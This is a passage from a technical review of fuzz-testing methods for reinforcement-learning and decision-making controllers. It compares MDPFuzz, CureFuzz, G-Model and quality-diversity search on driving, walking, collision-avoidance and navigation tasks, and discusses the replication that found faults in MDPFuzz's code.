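where s₀ is the starting state and the product runs over every pair of consecutive states. MDPFuzz needs only two estimates for this, one for single states (17 numbers) and one for pairs (34 numbers).

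Each estimate is a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. The standard method for fitting one, expectation-maximization, would reprocess all the data after every addition. MDPFuzz uses a version called DynEM, which keeps running statistics and updates them whenever the fuzzer finds a new sequence. Calculating a density for the driving task takes about 0.25 seconds, however many sequences the fuzzer has seen.

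In the paper's illustration, a sequence has a density of 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer keeps the start and updates the mixtures. The sequence's density then rises to 0.048. If a later mutation produces a similar sequence, the fuzzer will keep it only if its reward is lower than its seed's.

A fixed threshold is hard to justify, though, because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1 and depends on the units of measurement. If a tester converts one distance from feet to metres, the density of each state rises by a factor of 3.28. The formula multiplies these densities together, so the result for a sequence of 100 states grows by a factor of about 10⁵¹. Whether the same behaviour counts as new could therefore depend on the choice of unit.

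Long products also tend to be very small or very large. If each of the 99 ratios in a 100-state sequence is 0.9, their product is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 12,500. Values like 0.008 and 0.048 are probably rare in practice, and Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most values were close to zero or infinity.

### Crashes in 12 hours

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz three times on each of five controllers. The table gives their averages, along with the crash share and the time per test that follow from them:

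| Controller | Mutated starts | Crashes | Crashes per mutated start | Time per mutated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learner | 3,477 | 161.7 | 4.7% | 12.4 s |
| CARLA, imitation learner | 3,167 | 88.0 | 2.8% | 13.6 s |
| Walker | 6,602 | 124.0 | 1.9% | 6.5 s |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 135.7 | 0.08% | 0.27 s |
| Cooperative navigation | 531,200 | 80.7 | 0.015% | 0.08 s |

The crash totals are all within about a factor of two of each other, but the share of mutated starts that crash varies by a factor of about 300. The totals are similar only because the tasks with the rarest crashes also have the fastest simulators, so the fuzzer ran more starts on them. ACAS Xu and cooperative navigation simulate little physical detail, and their episodes take a fraction of a second. At the same crash rates, stopping every campaign after 3,000 mutated starts would have produced about 140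 crashes with the first driving controller, two or three with ACAS Xu, and probably none in navigation.

The fuzzer chooses its tests to cause crashes, so these shares are not failure rates. They are still more informative than the totals, because the length of the campaign and the speed of the computer affect them only by changing how much the fuzzer had time to learn.

On the walker task, Kang and colleagues ran 67 times as many episodes in their 12 hours of random testing as Pang and colleagues ran with MDPFuzz, and found about 8,000 crashes compared with 124. This doesn't show that random testing searches better, because the two teams used different computers and code, and a faster set-up can run more episodes in the same number of hours.

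Calculating densities can also take up much of the budget. At 0.25 seconds per sequence, the densities for 531,200 navigation tests would have taken 37 hours, three times as long as the whole campaign. The calculation must have been much quicker for navigation than for driving, perhaps because a fault in the code ended many of the tests early. On a task where an episode takes 12 seconds, a 0.25-second calculation adds only about 2% to the time per test.

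Even the same tool can give different totals on the same controllers. He and colleagues later ran MDPFuzz five times per controller, also for 12 hours. They found an average of 183 crashes with ACAS Xu instead of 136, but 52 in navigation instead of 81, and 120 with the first driving controller instead of 162. The results for the walker and the imitation learner were almost unchanged. A difference in computer speed alone would probably have moved all the totals in the same direction, so other differences in the set-up must have mattered too.

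### The missing random baseline

Pang and colleagues did not compare MDPFuzz with random testing. The only indication of how random testing would have done comes from the two hours they spent drawing seeds, which produced "almost no crashes" (one for the driving reinforcement learner).

At 12.4 seconds per run, the fuzzer could complete about 580 runs in two hours. The published algorithm runs each seed up to three times, once for its density and twice for its sensitivity, so the fuzzer tried at least roughly 190 seeds. That single crash in 190 seeds is a rate of about 0.5%, and the true rate is unlikely to have been above 3%. MDPFuzz reached 4.7%, so its tests were clearly more likely to cause a crash than random ones.

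However, the improvement may come from mutation itself rather than from choosing good seeds. According to *DiCriTest* (2025), a study of test generation, CARLA's detailed maps limit where vehicles can be placed, and testers have to choose scenarios from a prepared library. If random starts put every car neatly in its lane, any mutation that shifts or turns the cars makes the situation more unusual and perhaps more dangerous. Mutating randomly chosen seeds, without considering sensitivity, reward or density, might then also find many crashes. Comparing MDPFuzz with unguided mutation would show how much the guidance contributes.

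It is unclear whether fuzzing helped on the walker. MDPFuzz crashed it on 1.9% of mutated starts, barely more than the 1.6% to 1.8% that Kang and colleagues measured with random starts. Both teams tested a public walker trained with the same algorithm, for 300 steps per test. But at that random failure rate, Pang and colleagues' two hours of seed sampling should have produced several falls, which fits poorly with "almost no crashes". Their terrain or controller may have differed in some unreported way from those in the later study.

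### With and without coverage guidance

Pang and colleagues did compare MDPFuzz with the plain fuzzer, which keeps a start only if it lowers the reward. Both versions began with the same seeds and ran for 12 hours. For each controller, the researchers plotted the run with the median number of crashes of the three runs. MDPFuzz found many more crashes, which the researchers call strong evidence that the coverage guidance is useful.

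On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes in the first four hours. After that, the plain fuzzer found hardly any new crashes and soon stopped, while MDPFuzz found 37 more in the remaining eight hours. Pang and colleagues explain that the plain fuzzer had run out of seeds that could still lower the reward.

This explanation doesn't fit the published algorithm, which never removes seeds from the pool. Even without adding new seeds, the plain fuzzer could have kept mutating the old ones until time ran out. Its code must therefore have differed from the published description, and stopping early would have put it at a disadvantage.

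MDPFuzz found more crashes than the plain fuzzer with all five controllers, and its standard deviations were small, between about 5 and 13 crashes, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three runs. A problem with how the plain fuzzer was set up is more plausible. Mazouni and Gotlieb later found faults in the code and mostly reached the opposite conclusion. It would also have helped to report how many tests the plain fuzzer ran, because it doesn't need to calculate densities and should have tested more starts than MDPFuzz in the same time.

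Pang and colleagues also plotted the Gaussian mixtures for the driving reinforcement learner and found that MDPFuzz covered a larger area than the plain fuzzer. This is weaker evidence than the crash counts. MDPFuzz is designed to collect sequences that are unlikely under its mixtures, so their wider spread is unsurprising. A measure of coverage that the search did not use would be a fairer test.

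### How the four tasks became a shared set

Other researchers soon adopted the tasks. A year later, *Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* (2023), which introduced G-Model, described its five benchmarks from driving, aircraft collision avoidance and games as "widely used". On the same four tasks, He and colleagues tested the same controllers as Pang and colleagues, and reused their mutation code. This makes the two studies' results easier to compare, but any fault in the shared code would affect both.

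Later studies often used only part of the set. *DiCriTest* kept ACAS Xu, the walker and both driving controllers, but left out navigation. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) kept ACAS Xu, navigation and the walker, and added two simple games. Kang and colleagues kept walking and driving, and added Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. They first estimated each controller's failure rate with random tests, following Uesato and colleagues.

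MDPFuzz became a standard baseline, even on tasks it was not designed around. *DreamTest* ran it on a parking task with a limit of 50 tests, and it found 0.5 failures on average, the same as random testing. A fuzzer has little chance to build on its earlier results in so few tests, so this result is weak evidence of how MDPFuzz would do in a 12-hour campaign.

Outside this line of work, the four tasks are less common. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025. Lin and colleagues took the following counts from the review, including only environments that more than two papers had tested:

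| Environment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 12 |
| Mountain Car | 8 |
| Lunar Lander | 7 |
| BipedalWalker | 4 |
| CARLA | 4 |
| Cooperative navigation | 3 |
| Frozen Lake, Super Mario and Taxi | 3 each |

The three most common environments are small control problems that run quickly on any computer. Sunba and colleagues list reliance on simple tasks as one of the field's main challenges. The walker and CARLA are an improvement by that standard, but each appears in only four papers.

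ACAS Xu is missing from the list, although at least four papers had tested it by May 2025: the ones that introduced MDPFuzz, G-Model and the fuzzer by He and colleagues, and the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb. The review may have excluded it because its networks were not trained with reinforcement learning. The count for navigation also looks too low, since MDPFuzz, the fuzzer by He and colleagues, the replication and MASTest all used it. The review probably left out some of these papers, so its counts are better for comparing popular environments with rare ones than for ranking the four tasks.

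## New fuzzers and measures of crash diversity, from 2023

The 2022 crash totals for MDPFuzz may include the same fault many times, because a fuzzer can mutate the same near miss repeatedly. Mazouni et al. argue that testers should look for varied and informative failures instead of as many as possible. He et al. add that each repeat wastes computing time that could be used to find new faults.

The objection is hard to settle because a neural network has no faulty line of code. In ordinary software, two crashes come from the same bug if one fix removes both. A tester could retrain a controller on one crash and see which others disappear, but retraining is slow and may change unrelated behaviour.

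Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the start or the trajectory differs. They argue that a car might hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions because of different flaws, such as misjudging the situation in one case and reacting too slowly in the other. That is possible, but almost any mutation changes the trajectory a little, so this rule can't detect repeats.

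Four newer methods steer the search toward variety. They differ mainly in which part of an episode they compare with earlier episodes.

### Generating starts with unusual endings

*Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* introduces G-Model, a tool that produces test cases with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the network learns to remove random noise added to examples. It can then start from pure noise and remove the noise step by step until the result resembles the training examples.

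G-Model trains its diffusion model on ordinary test cases, so the starting states it generates tend to be realistic. A random mutation might put a car inside a wall, but a model trained only on cars on roads rarely will. Without further guidance, the model would mostly generate ordinary tests, so G-Model runs the controller from the generated states and fine-tunes the model with a reward for episodes whose final states differ from those of earlier episodes.

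G-Model looks only at the final state of an episode. If one robot trips on a stump and another stumbles into a pit, but both end up in the same position, it treats the second fall as familiar. He et al. criticise G-Model for ignoring the hundreds of states in between and for retraining its generator in every round, which can take a long time.

### Novelty as prediction error

CureFuzz, the fuzzer by He and colleagues, considers every state in the episode. It uses two small neural networks with the same structure. The target network T has random weights that never change, so its outputs mean nothing in themselves. The predictor network P learns to reproduce those outputs for the states that occur during testing. The novelty of a state s is the predictor's error:

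E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

The predictor's error is small for a state similar to many it has trained on, and usually large for a state unlike any of them. The algorithm only predicts the target network's output for states that have already occurred, although He and colleagues introduce the method as predicting the states that follow. A large error therefore means that a state is unfamiliar, but does not show whether the simulator behaved unexpectedly.

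The novelty of an episode is the average error over its states. Averaging avoids the extreme values that MDPFuzz gets from multiplying many densities, but it can hide a short event. Suppose a car drives normally for 95 frames with an error of 0.01 each, then skids for five frames with an error of 0.2 each. The average is about 0.02, the same as for a drive that was slightly unusual throughout.

CureFuzz chooses which seed to mutate using a score called energy:

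energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

Here r is the total reward, i is the novelty, and d is how far the final state moves when the start changes slightly. The factors α, β and γ weight the terms. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and γ = 0.1, for example, a seed with a reward of 50, a novelty of 0.2 and a distance of 3 has an energy of about 2.1. Raising its novelty to 2 increases the energy to 8.3, so CureFuzz would pick it about four times as often. If its novelty stayed at 0.2, the seed would need a reward of about −190 to reach the same energy.

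CureFuzz decides which new starts to keep in the same way as MDPFuzz, but with this novelty score in place of the density.

### Stopping unpromising episodes early

SeqDivFuzz, also from 2023, is designed to avoid spending time on repeats. According to Kang and colleagues, it monitors each episode and stops it if the states so far are too similar to stored reference sequences, called golden sequences.

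It measures similarity with a Siamese network, which passes two sequences through the same network and compares the outputs. A voting rule then determines whether the episode continues, presumably with each of several reference sequences counting as one vote.

If the tool stops half of all episodes a third of the way through, the average episode takes two thirds of its normal time, so 50% more tests fit into the same number of hours. The tool saves time only if its comparisons take less time than the rest of the stopped episodes would have. It can also miss crashes, because two episodes may look alike for eight seconds and then end differently.

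*Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents IIFuzzing, which learns to predict which episodes will not end in failure and stops them early. It would therefore let an episode that resembles an earlier crash continue, whereas SeqDivFuzz would tend to stop it. In four common test set-ups, IIFuzzing found 16.7% to 54.5% more failures than a recent fuzzer in the same time, and the failures were more varied.

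### One test for each kind of behaviour

Quality-diversity search comes from robotics, where researchers use it to find many different ways of doing a task well. Mazouni and colleagues adapted it to testing. They first choose two numbers that describe how the controller behaves during an episode. For the walker, these are its distance from the goal and the angle of its hull, both averaged over the episode. The two numbers form a grid of 50 × 50 cells. The MAP-Elites algorithm then works as follows:

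1. Run 1,000 random tests and place each one in the cell that matches the controller's behaviour.
2. If several tests fall into the same cell, keep only the one with the lowest reward.
3. Pick a stored test, mutate it and run the controller from the new start.
4. Store the new test if its cell is empty or if it earned less reward than the test already there.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget of 5,000 tests runs out.

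The researchers also tried Novelty Search, which ignores the reward and favours tests whose behaviour is far from that of earlier ones. They ran both methods, MDPFuzz and random testing ten times on the walker and on two other tasks, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and driving a taxi on a grid. These are the differences in the number of failures found, compared with random testing:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
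|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

On the walker, all three methods found more falls than random testing, but none found falls in significantly more cells of the behaviour grid. By this measure, the extra falls did not significantly increase diversity, which is consistent with the objection to crash totals.

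The grid may also miss real differences between falls. Suppose a robot walks normally for 190 steps and then tips over during the last ten, with an average hull angle of 46° in those steps. Tipping forward rather than backward changes the average hull angle over the whole episode by less than 5°, so the two kinds of fall could easily end up in the same cell or in neighbouring ones.

On Lunar Lander, two measures of diversity gave conflicting results. MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, but the final states of the failures found by the quality-diversity methods were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape, which would explain why the landings varied more than the final states.

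Someone has to choose the two numbers, and the choice affects how many failures the search finds. With four different pairs for the walker, Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. MAP-Elites varied less and always found at least 11.5% more failures than random testing. He et al. left a similar tool, DeepHyperion, out of their comparison because they lacked the expertise to choose suitable features for their tasks.

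Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues address this problem in a later journal article, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*. They allow randomness in the episodes and use it to define a behaviour space that needs no knowledge of the task. They conclude that quality diversity makes the failures more varied without significantly reducing their number. This claim is more cautious than the first study's result that MAP-Elites found more failures than random testing on all three tasks.

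### Crash totals for CureFuzz

He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and G-Model on the five controllers from the 2022 study. Each campaign lasted 12 hours, and the table shows the average number of crashes over five runs. The last column is for CureFuzz without its two curiosity networks.

| Controller | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
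| CARLA, reinforcement learner | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learner | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| Walker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Cooperative navigation | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes with every controller except the navigating agents. With those, G-Model found more than twice as many, mostly near the edge of the arena. The differences are statistically significant, but the comparison did not include random testing, as in the 2022 study.

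Part of CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz could come from running more tests in the same time. MDPFuzz needed up to about a second per test to choose and evaluate seeds, while CureFuzz needed at most 0.011 seconds. Combining this saving with the time per test that follows from the results of Pang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many extra tests CureFuzz could run:

| Controller | Time per MDPFuzz test | Time saved per test | Extra tests | Extra crashes |
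|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learner | 12.4 s | 0.85 s | 7% | 146% |
| CARLA, imitation learner | 13.6 s | 0.98 s | 8% | 110% |
| Walker | 6.5 s | 0.96 s | 17% | 422% |
| Cooperative navigation | 0.08 s | 0.03 s | about 50% | 62% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.27 s | 0.23 s | over 500% | 46% |

These figures combine measurements from two computers, so only large differences are meaningful. Speed explains very little of CureFuzz's lead over MDPFuzz in driving and walking, but could explain most of it in navigation. On ACAS Xu, CureFuzz found 46% more crashes but may have run several times as many tests, in which case each of its tests was less likely to cause a crash.

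The version without curiosity is better evidence that the novelty measure itself helps, since removing the two networks can only have made the tool faster. It found fewer crashes than full CureFuzz with all five controllers, and fewer than MDPFuzz with four. With the fifth, the walker, it found almost three times as many falls as MDPFuzz, so a large part of full CureFuzz's lead there must come from other differences between the two tools.

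### Counting occupied grid cells

To measure diversity, He and colleagues divided the range of each variable into 5, 10 or 100 bins. Two crashes count as the same type if all their variables fall into the same bins, that is, if both lie in the same cell of the grid. These are the results for CureFuzz:

| Controller | All crashes | Distinct, 5 bins | Distinct, 10 bins | Distinct, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
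| CARLA, reinforcement learner | 295 | 10 | 30 | 89 |
| CARLA, imitation learner | 181 | 10 | 28 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 268 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperative navigation | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| Walker | 658 | 658 (no bins) | – | – |

It would be wrong to conclude that the navigating agents have 85 different faults and the aircraft networks only 17. With 5 bins per variable, a grid with d variables has 5^d cells. The published coverage figures fit 12 variables for navigation and four for ACAS Xu:

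| | ACAS Xu | Cooperative navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 4 | 12 |
| Cells with 5 bins | 625 | about 244 million |
| Expected pairs in the same cell, for 85 crashes scattered at random | 5.7 | 0.000015 |
| Chance of staying in the same cell if each variable has a 90% chance of staying in its bin | 66% | 28% |

In navigation, two crashes from unrelated starts almost never share a cell, even if both happen because two agents chose the same landmark. A small mutation can also easily move a crash into a new cell. If mutations changed all 12 variables, only 28% of mutated crashes would stay in their original cell. Navigation mutations probably change only six, which raises the share to 53%, but almost half of the mutated crashes would still count as new.

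The number of variables does not fully explain the ACAS Xu result. CureFuzz's 268 crashes occupied only 12 of the 625 cells, whereas crashes scattered at random would occupy about 218. With 100 bins per variable, there are 100 million cells, so nearly every randomly scattered crash would have its own, but CureFuzz's crashes occupied only 17. Crashes that share one of these smaller cells differ by less than 1% of the range in every variable. Since the cells hold an average of 16 crashes each, most of the crashes are probably near-copies of a few starts. MDPFuzz's crashes were even more concentrated, with 183 in nine cells.

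G-Model's navigation crashes show that the measure can detect repeats even with 12 variables. Its 185 crashes occupied 105 cells with 5 bins, 156 with 10 bins and 185 with 100 bins. Unrelated crashes would almost never share a cell, so the 80 crashes that added no new cell with 5 bins must have had starts similar to those of other crashes. With 100 bins, every crash has its own cell, so the measure no longer detects this similarity.

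For the driving tasks, the grid can't include all of the roughly 400 numbers in a test case. The coverage figures make sense only if the grid uses three or four variables, probably the position of the controlled car and perhaps its angle. If so, hitting a van and hitting a fence count as one type of crash when the car starts in the same place.

The walker's ground types are already whole numbers, so they don't need to be binned. He and colleagues count every different course as a distinct crash, so the distinct and total counts are identical for all three tools. If only the first four ground types affect a 300-step test, there are 4⁴ = 256 different openings, and at least 402 of the 658 falls repeated an opening that had already led to a fall. Falls with the same opening could still differ in the sizes of the obstacles, but the measure doesn't include those.

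Comparing tools on the same task with the same grid is still reasonable. On ACAS Xu, CureFuzz's count of 17 cells, against nine for MDPFuzz, suggests that CureFuzz searched more widely. But the cells describe how each run starts, so they can't show whether the controller made the same mistake each time.

### The effect of hardware on crash counts

When He and colleagues reran MDPFuzz, its total rose by about 47 crashes on ACAS Xu and fell by about 28 in navigation. The margins of error in the rerun were about 16 and 9 crashes, so chance is unlikely to explain either change. In a campaign with a time limit,

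crashes = (total time ÷ time per test) × share of tests that crash

and the time per test depends on the computer. A different computer could explain both changes only if it was faster at one task and slower at the other. This is possible, because a computer may have a fast graphics card and a slow processor, and the tasks use them to different degrees.

He et al. spent one hour collecting random seeds for ACAS Xu, half an hour for navigation, and two hours for the other tasks.

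Hardware can even change which tool looks best, because a tool's own calculations take up a larger share of the time when the simulator is fast. The 12-hour campaigns by Kang and colleagues, all on the same hardware, show how much this matters:

| Tool | Walking tests | Time per walking test | Driving tests | Time per driving test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 0.10 s | 2,377 | 18.2 s |
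| Quality diversity | 131,919 | 0.33 s | 2,175 | 19.9 s |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 0.43 s | 2,380 | 18.2 s |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 0.49 s | 2,217 | 19.5 s |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 5.8 s | 2,067 | 20.9 s |

CureFuzz added about 0.4 seconds to each walking test, which reduced the number of tests by 80% compared with random testing. If each walking test had taken 6.5 seconds, as in the 2022 study, the same 0.4 seconds would have reduced the number by only 6%. A slower simulator would therefore have made CureFuzz look much better relative to random testing, even with the same search.

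SeqDivFuzz stops episodes early to save time, but it ran only one-sixtieth as many walking tests as random testing and 13% fewer driving tests. If these counts include the stopped episodes, its comparisons took more time than they saved.

Setting the budget in tests, as Mazouni and colleagues did, makes results from different computers easier to compare. But it doesn't show how slow a tool is, so it is best to report both the number of tests and the hours. The right number of tests also depends on the task. At the speed of the random tests in the table, 5,000 tests take about eight minutes for walking and 25 hours for driving.

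## The replication of MDPFuzz, 2024

Mazouni and Gotlieb replicated MDPFuzz using budgets in both hours and tests, which can favour different tools. They first ran the original code in campaigns of 12 to 24 hours, then wrote their own version and gave it 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. They mainly wanted to know whether coverage guidance helps, since Pang and colleagues had reported that it leads to many more crashes. In most of the replication experiments, the guidance made no clear difference or made the results worse.

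### Code that differed from the paper

Nobody could have repeated the 2022 experiments with the published code without changing it. Mazouni and Gotlieb emailed the original authors about the differences they had found and received replies to most of their questions.

| Published method | Code | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the density ratios as they are | Lowers every ratio above 1 to 1 | Probably a deliberate simplification, according to the replicators |
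| Both Gaussian mixtures learn from every state in a new sequence | One learns only from the first state, the other from 10% of the states | The authors considered this a good trade-off between speed and accuracy, because the mixtures can't represent long sequences well |
| Two hours of sampling seeds | A fixed number of seeds | The authors had sampled for two hours, but did not explain the code |
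| 10 bell-shaped curves per mixture (K), threshold τ = 0.01, update weight γ = 0.01 | Different values on every task, such as K = 1 for navigation | The authors had used the values on the left and changed the code later for debugging |
| Comparison with the plain fuzzer on every task | Plain fuzzer only for walking | The authors suggested changing the condition for keeping a start |

Capping the ratios at 1 can change which sequences count as new. Suppose a sequence has 100 ratios, half of them 2 and half 0.5, and its starting state has a density of 1. The published formula gives the sequence a density of 1, far above the threshold, so it counts as familiar. With the cap, the twos become ones and the density falls to 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so the same sequence counts as new.

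The way the mixtures are trained may have the opposite effect. The mixture that supplies the denominators of the ratios is trained only on starting states. A car at full speed is in a very different state from a parked one, so this mixture probably assigns most later states a very low density. Dividing by this density gives a large ratio, which the cap reduces to 1. The later part of an episode may therefore have hardly affected whether the fuzzer classified the episode as new, although the guidance is meant to detect new behaviour.

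### Faults in navigation and walking

The navigation code had two faults that interacted. First, the fuzzer's pool stored references to starting states instead of copies. The simulator updated the referenced objects during each episode, so by the end, each stored "start" contained the agents' final positions. The fuzzer then mutated these end states, in which the agents had often just collided or already covered the landmarks, so the resulting tests were likely to be very short.

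This fault let the fuzzers run more than twice as many tests as the repaired versions in the same time. Without it, they would probably have run fewer than 266,000 navigation tests in 2022, rather than 531,200.

The second fault affected the measurement of sensitivity. The code calculated the slightly changed start but never ran the controller from it. It reran the original start instead, which should have given the same reward and a sensitivity of zero. The first fault hid this problem because the stored state had changed by the second run. Mazouni and Gotlieb considered repairing only the first fault, but found that the program couldn't handle sensitivities of zero, because every seed's chance of selection would have been 0/0.

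In the walking task, someone had disabled the code that ensured each mutation changed the course, so about 20% of mutations left it unchanged. Restoring that code had no visible effect on the results. This may be because the simulator drew new obstacle sizes for each run, so even an unchanged course was not exactly the same test.

It is uncertain whether these faults were in the 2022 code, because MDPFuzz's developers had changed it since. Mazouni and Gotlieb think the navigation faults were. In navigation, MDPFuzz found more crashes than the plain fuzzer with the faulty code, as in the original study, but fewer after both faults were repaired. This supports their view, but the rerun also contradicted the original results on ACAS Xu and walking, where no such fault could explain the difference. The match in navigation could therefore be a coincidence.

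### Rerunning the original code

For the rerun, Mazouni and Gotlieb restored the confirmed parameter values and the two hours of sampling. They added the missing plain fuzzers by copying the MDPFuzz code and removing everything related to coverage. Each campaign lasted 12 hours, except in CARLA, where they doubled both the sampling and the fuzzing time. They ran each campaign three times.

The plain fuzzer found more crashes than MDPFuzz on three of the four repaired tasks: ACAS Xu, walking and navigation. It was ahead from the start of fuzzing and ran far more tests, completing as many in less than six hours as MDPFuzz did in 12.

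In CARLA, MDPFuzz found more crashes than the plain fuzzer, even though the plain fuzzer ran as many tests in 16 hours as MDPFuzz ran in 24. The guidance therefore made each test more likely to cause a crash, by enough to make up for the slower testing.

The density calculation alone is unlikely to have taken those eight hours. He and colleagues measured less than a second of analysis per CARLA test in 2022, when each test took more than 12 seconds. The rest of the difference may come from the simulator. Whenever the fuzzer keeps a start, it runs the controller again to measure sensitivity, and coverage guidance adds another criterion for keeping starts. On a slow simulator, these extra episodes could take longer than the density calculation.

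Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used a slow version of the plain fuzzer. In the published code for the walking task, the plain fuzzer still calculated densities and then ignored them. The original authors suggested changing only the condition for keeping a start, which would have left the same unused calculation in the other tasks. A plain fuzzer built this way would lose most of its speed advantage.

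That explains only part of the 2022 result. Judging by the later comparison with equal numbers of tests, the plain fuzzer should do about as well as MDPFuzz on most tasks even without its speed advantage. In 2022, it did much worse with all five controllers, so some other difference in code or settings must have contributed. The published material does not show what it was.

### Seven tasks with 5,000 tests each

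In the second step, Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote MDPFuzz again from the description in the paper, without the cap on the ratios or the reduced learning. They also added random testing and three tasks:

- **Cart Pole.** The pole has to stay balanced for up to 400 steps.
- **Lunar Lander.** An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the controller fails if the spacecraft crashes or leaves the visible area.
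- **Taxi.** The grid measures 18 × 13. A collision or an impossible action, such as dropping off a passenger from an empty taxi, counts as a failure.

They ran each method five times per task, or three times in CARLA. The results were as follows:

| Task | Plain fuzzer compared with MDPFuzz | Both fuzzers compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 175% more failures | Better |
| CARLA | 33% more failures | Better |
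| Walking, navigation, Cart Pole, Taxi | No clear difference | Better |
| Lunar Lander | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the plain fuzzer "systematically outperforms" MDPFuzz. This is true of speed, but it overstates the difference in the number of failures found, which was clear on only two tasks. The plain fuzzer's results on ACAS Xu also varied widely between runs, so the 175% is a rough estimate. A safer conclusion is that MDPFuzz's guidance helped on none of the seven tasks and may have made results worse on two.

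The comparison with random testing is a little unfair to the fuzzers. Each began with 1,000 randomly sampled starts, and the tests used for this counted towards its budget of 5,000. At least a fifth of each fuzzer's tests were therefore no better than random, but the fuzzers still outperformed random testing on six tasks.

MDPFuzz might lose some of that lead if the methods were compared by time. On six of the seven tasks, it took more than twice as long as the plain fuzzer to run its 5,000 tests. Where random starts are quick to generate, random testing could have run about 10,000 tests in the time MDPFuzz took and found about twice as many failures. The plain fuzzer doesn't have this problem, because it spends most of its time running the controller.

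The two CARLA results also conflict, since MDPFuzz did better in the rerun but the plain fuzzer did better with the new code. The longer campaigns may have given the guidance more time to work. The rerun also used the original code's capped ratios, while the new version followed the published formula, so the undocumented cap may have made the guidance useful. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were only three runs and the simulator gives different results each time. Running the new version with and without the cap would test whether the cap matters.

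Some of the tasks also seem to have been much easier to fail than in 2022. Mazouni and Gotlieb call Lunar Lander by far the hardest task for the testers, with a failure rate of about 0.5%. This implies that the other six controllers failed more often on random tests. In the original study, only 0.08% of the starts that MDPFuzz generated for ACAS Xu led to a crash, and only 0.015% in navigation. Repairing the navigation code may account for part of the increase in navigation. The reason for the increase on ACAS Xu is unclear. Starts with the aircraft closer together would produce more crashes, but would also be more likely to be unsolvable.

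### The time cost of densities

For an episode of M states, MDPFuzz calculates 1 + 2M densities. With 100 states and 10 curves per mixture, it evaluates about 2,000 bell-shaped curves after every test. This took a small part of the total time only in CARLA, where the simulation is slow. On the other six tasks, the new version spent longer calculating coverage than testing the controller.

Analysis time rises quickly with longer episodes and larger states. When Lin and colleagues tried the guidance on Humanoid, where episodes last up to 1,000 steps, analysing one test took about 553 seconds. Preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched the guidance off for that task.

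Pang and colleagues had described the overhead as modest, though they noted that MDPFuzz took a larger share of the time on the fast ACAS Xu and navigation simulators. They recommended fast simulation where possible because it leaves more time for fuzzing. With coverage guidance, however, calculating densities takes up much of the time saved.

The results with equal numbers of tests suggest that the guidance was also a poor way to choose which starts to keep. Time can't explain those results, because each method ran 5,000 tests, however long they took.

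### Densities near zero or infinity

Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were near zero or infinity, which follows from the formula. Each ratio estimates the density of the next state given the current one, and with many variables, even a single ratio can be extremely large or small.

Take a driving state with 17 numbers, and suppose the mixtures predict each number of the next state with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the next state is exactly the predicted one, the ratio is

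(1 / (0.1 · √(2π)))¹⁷ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰

An episode of 100 states has 99 such ratios, and their product is more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic can only store numbers up to about 10³⁰⁸, so the program would record infinity. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, each ratio is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ and the product is about 10⁻⁶⁷², which the computer rounds to zero.

The density therefore works almost like a switch. If nearly every sequence gets infinity, none of them counts as new, and MDPFuzz behaves like the plain fuzzer but takes longer. If nearly every sequence gets zero, MDPFuzz keeps almost every start that doesn't crash and becomes less likely to pick the promising ones. Suppose the pool has 100 starts that lowered the reward and 900 that the fuzzer kept only because they seemed new. If all are equally sensitive, the fuzzer picks a promising one only 10% of the time.

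A better measure of novelty might still help. Instead of multiplying the ratios, a tester could average their logarithms over the number of steps. This would avoid values of zero and infinity and make episodes of different lengths easier to compare. CureFuzz's curiosity score, which is also an average over the states, did increase the number of crashes. Mazouni and Gotlieb advise against MDPFuzz's coverage model, but say that more research is needed before rejecting coverage guidance in general.

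### Other parameter values

Poorly chosen parameters could also have made the guidance look useless, so Mazouni and Gotlieb tried other values. They first set the threshold τ to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The choice made no substantial difference on any task, as expected if most densities are near zero or infinity. For a sequence with 99 ratios and a starting density of 1, raising τ from 0.01 to 1 changes the decision only if the geometric mean of the ratios is between about 0.955 and 1.

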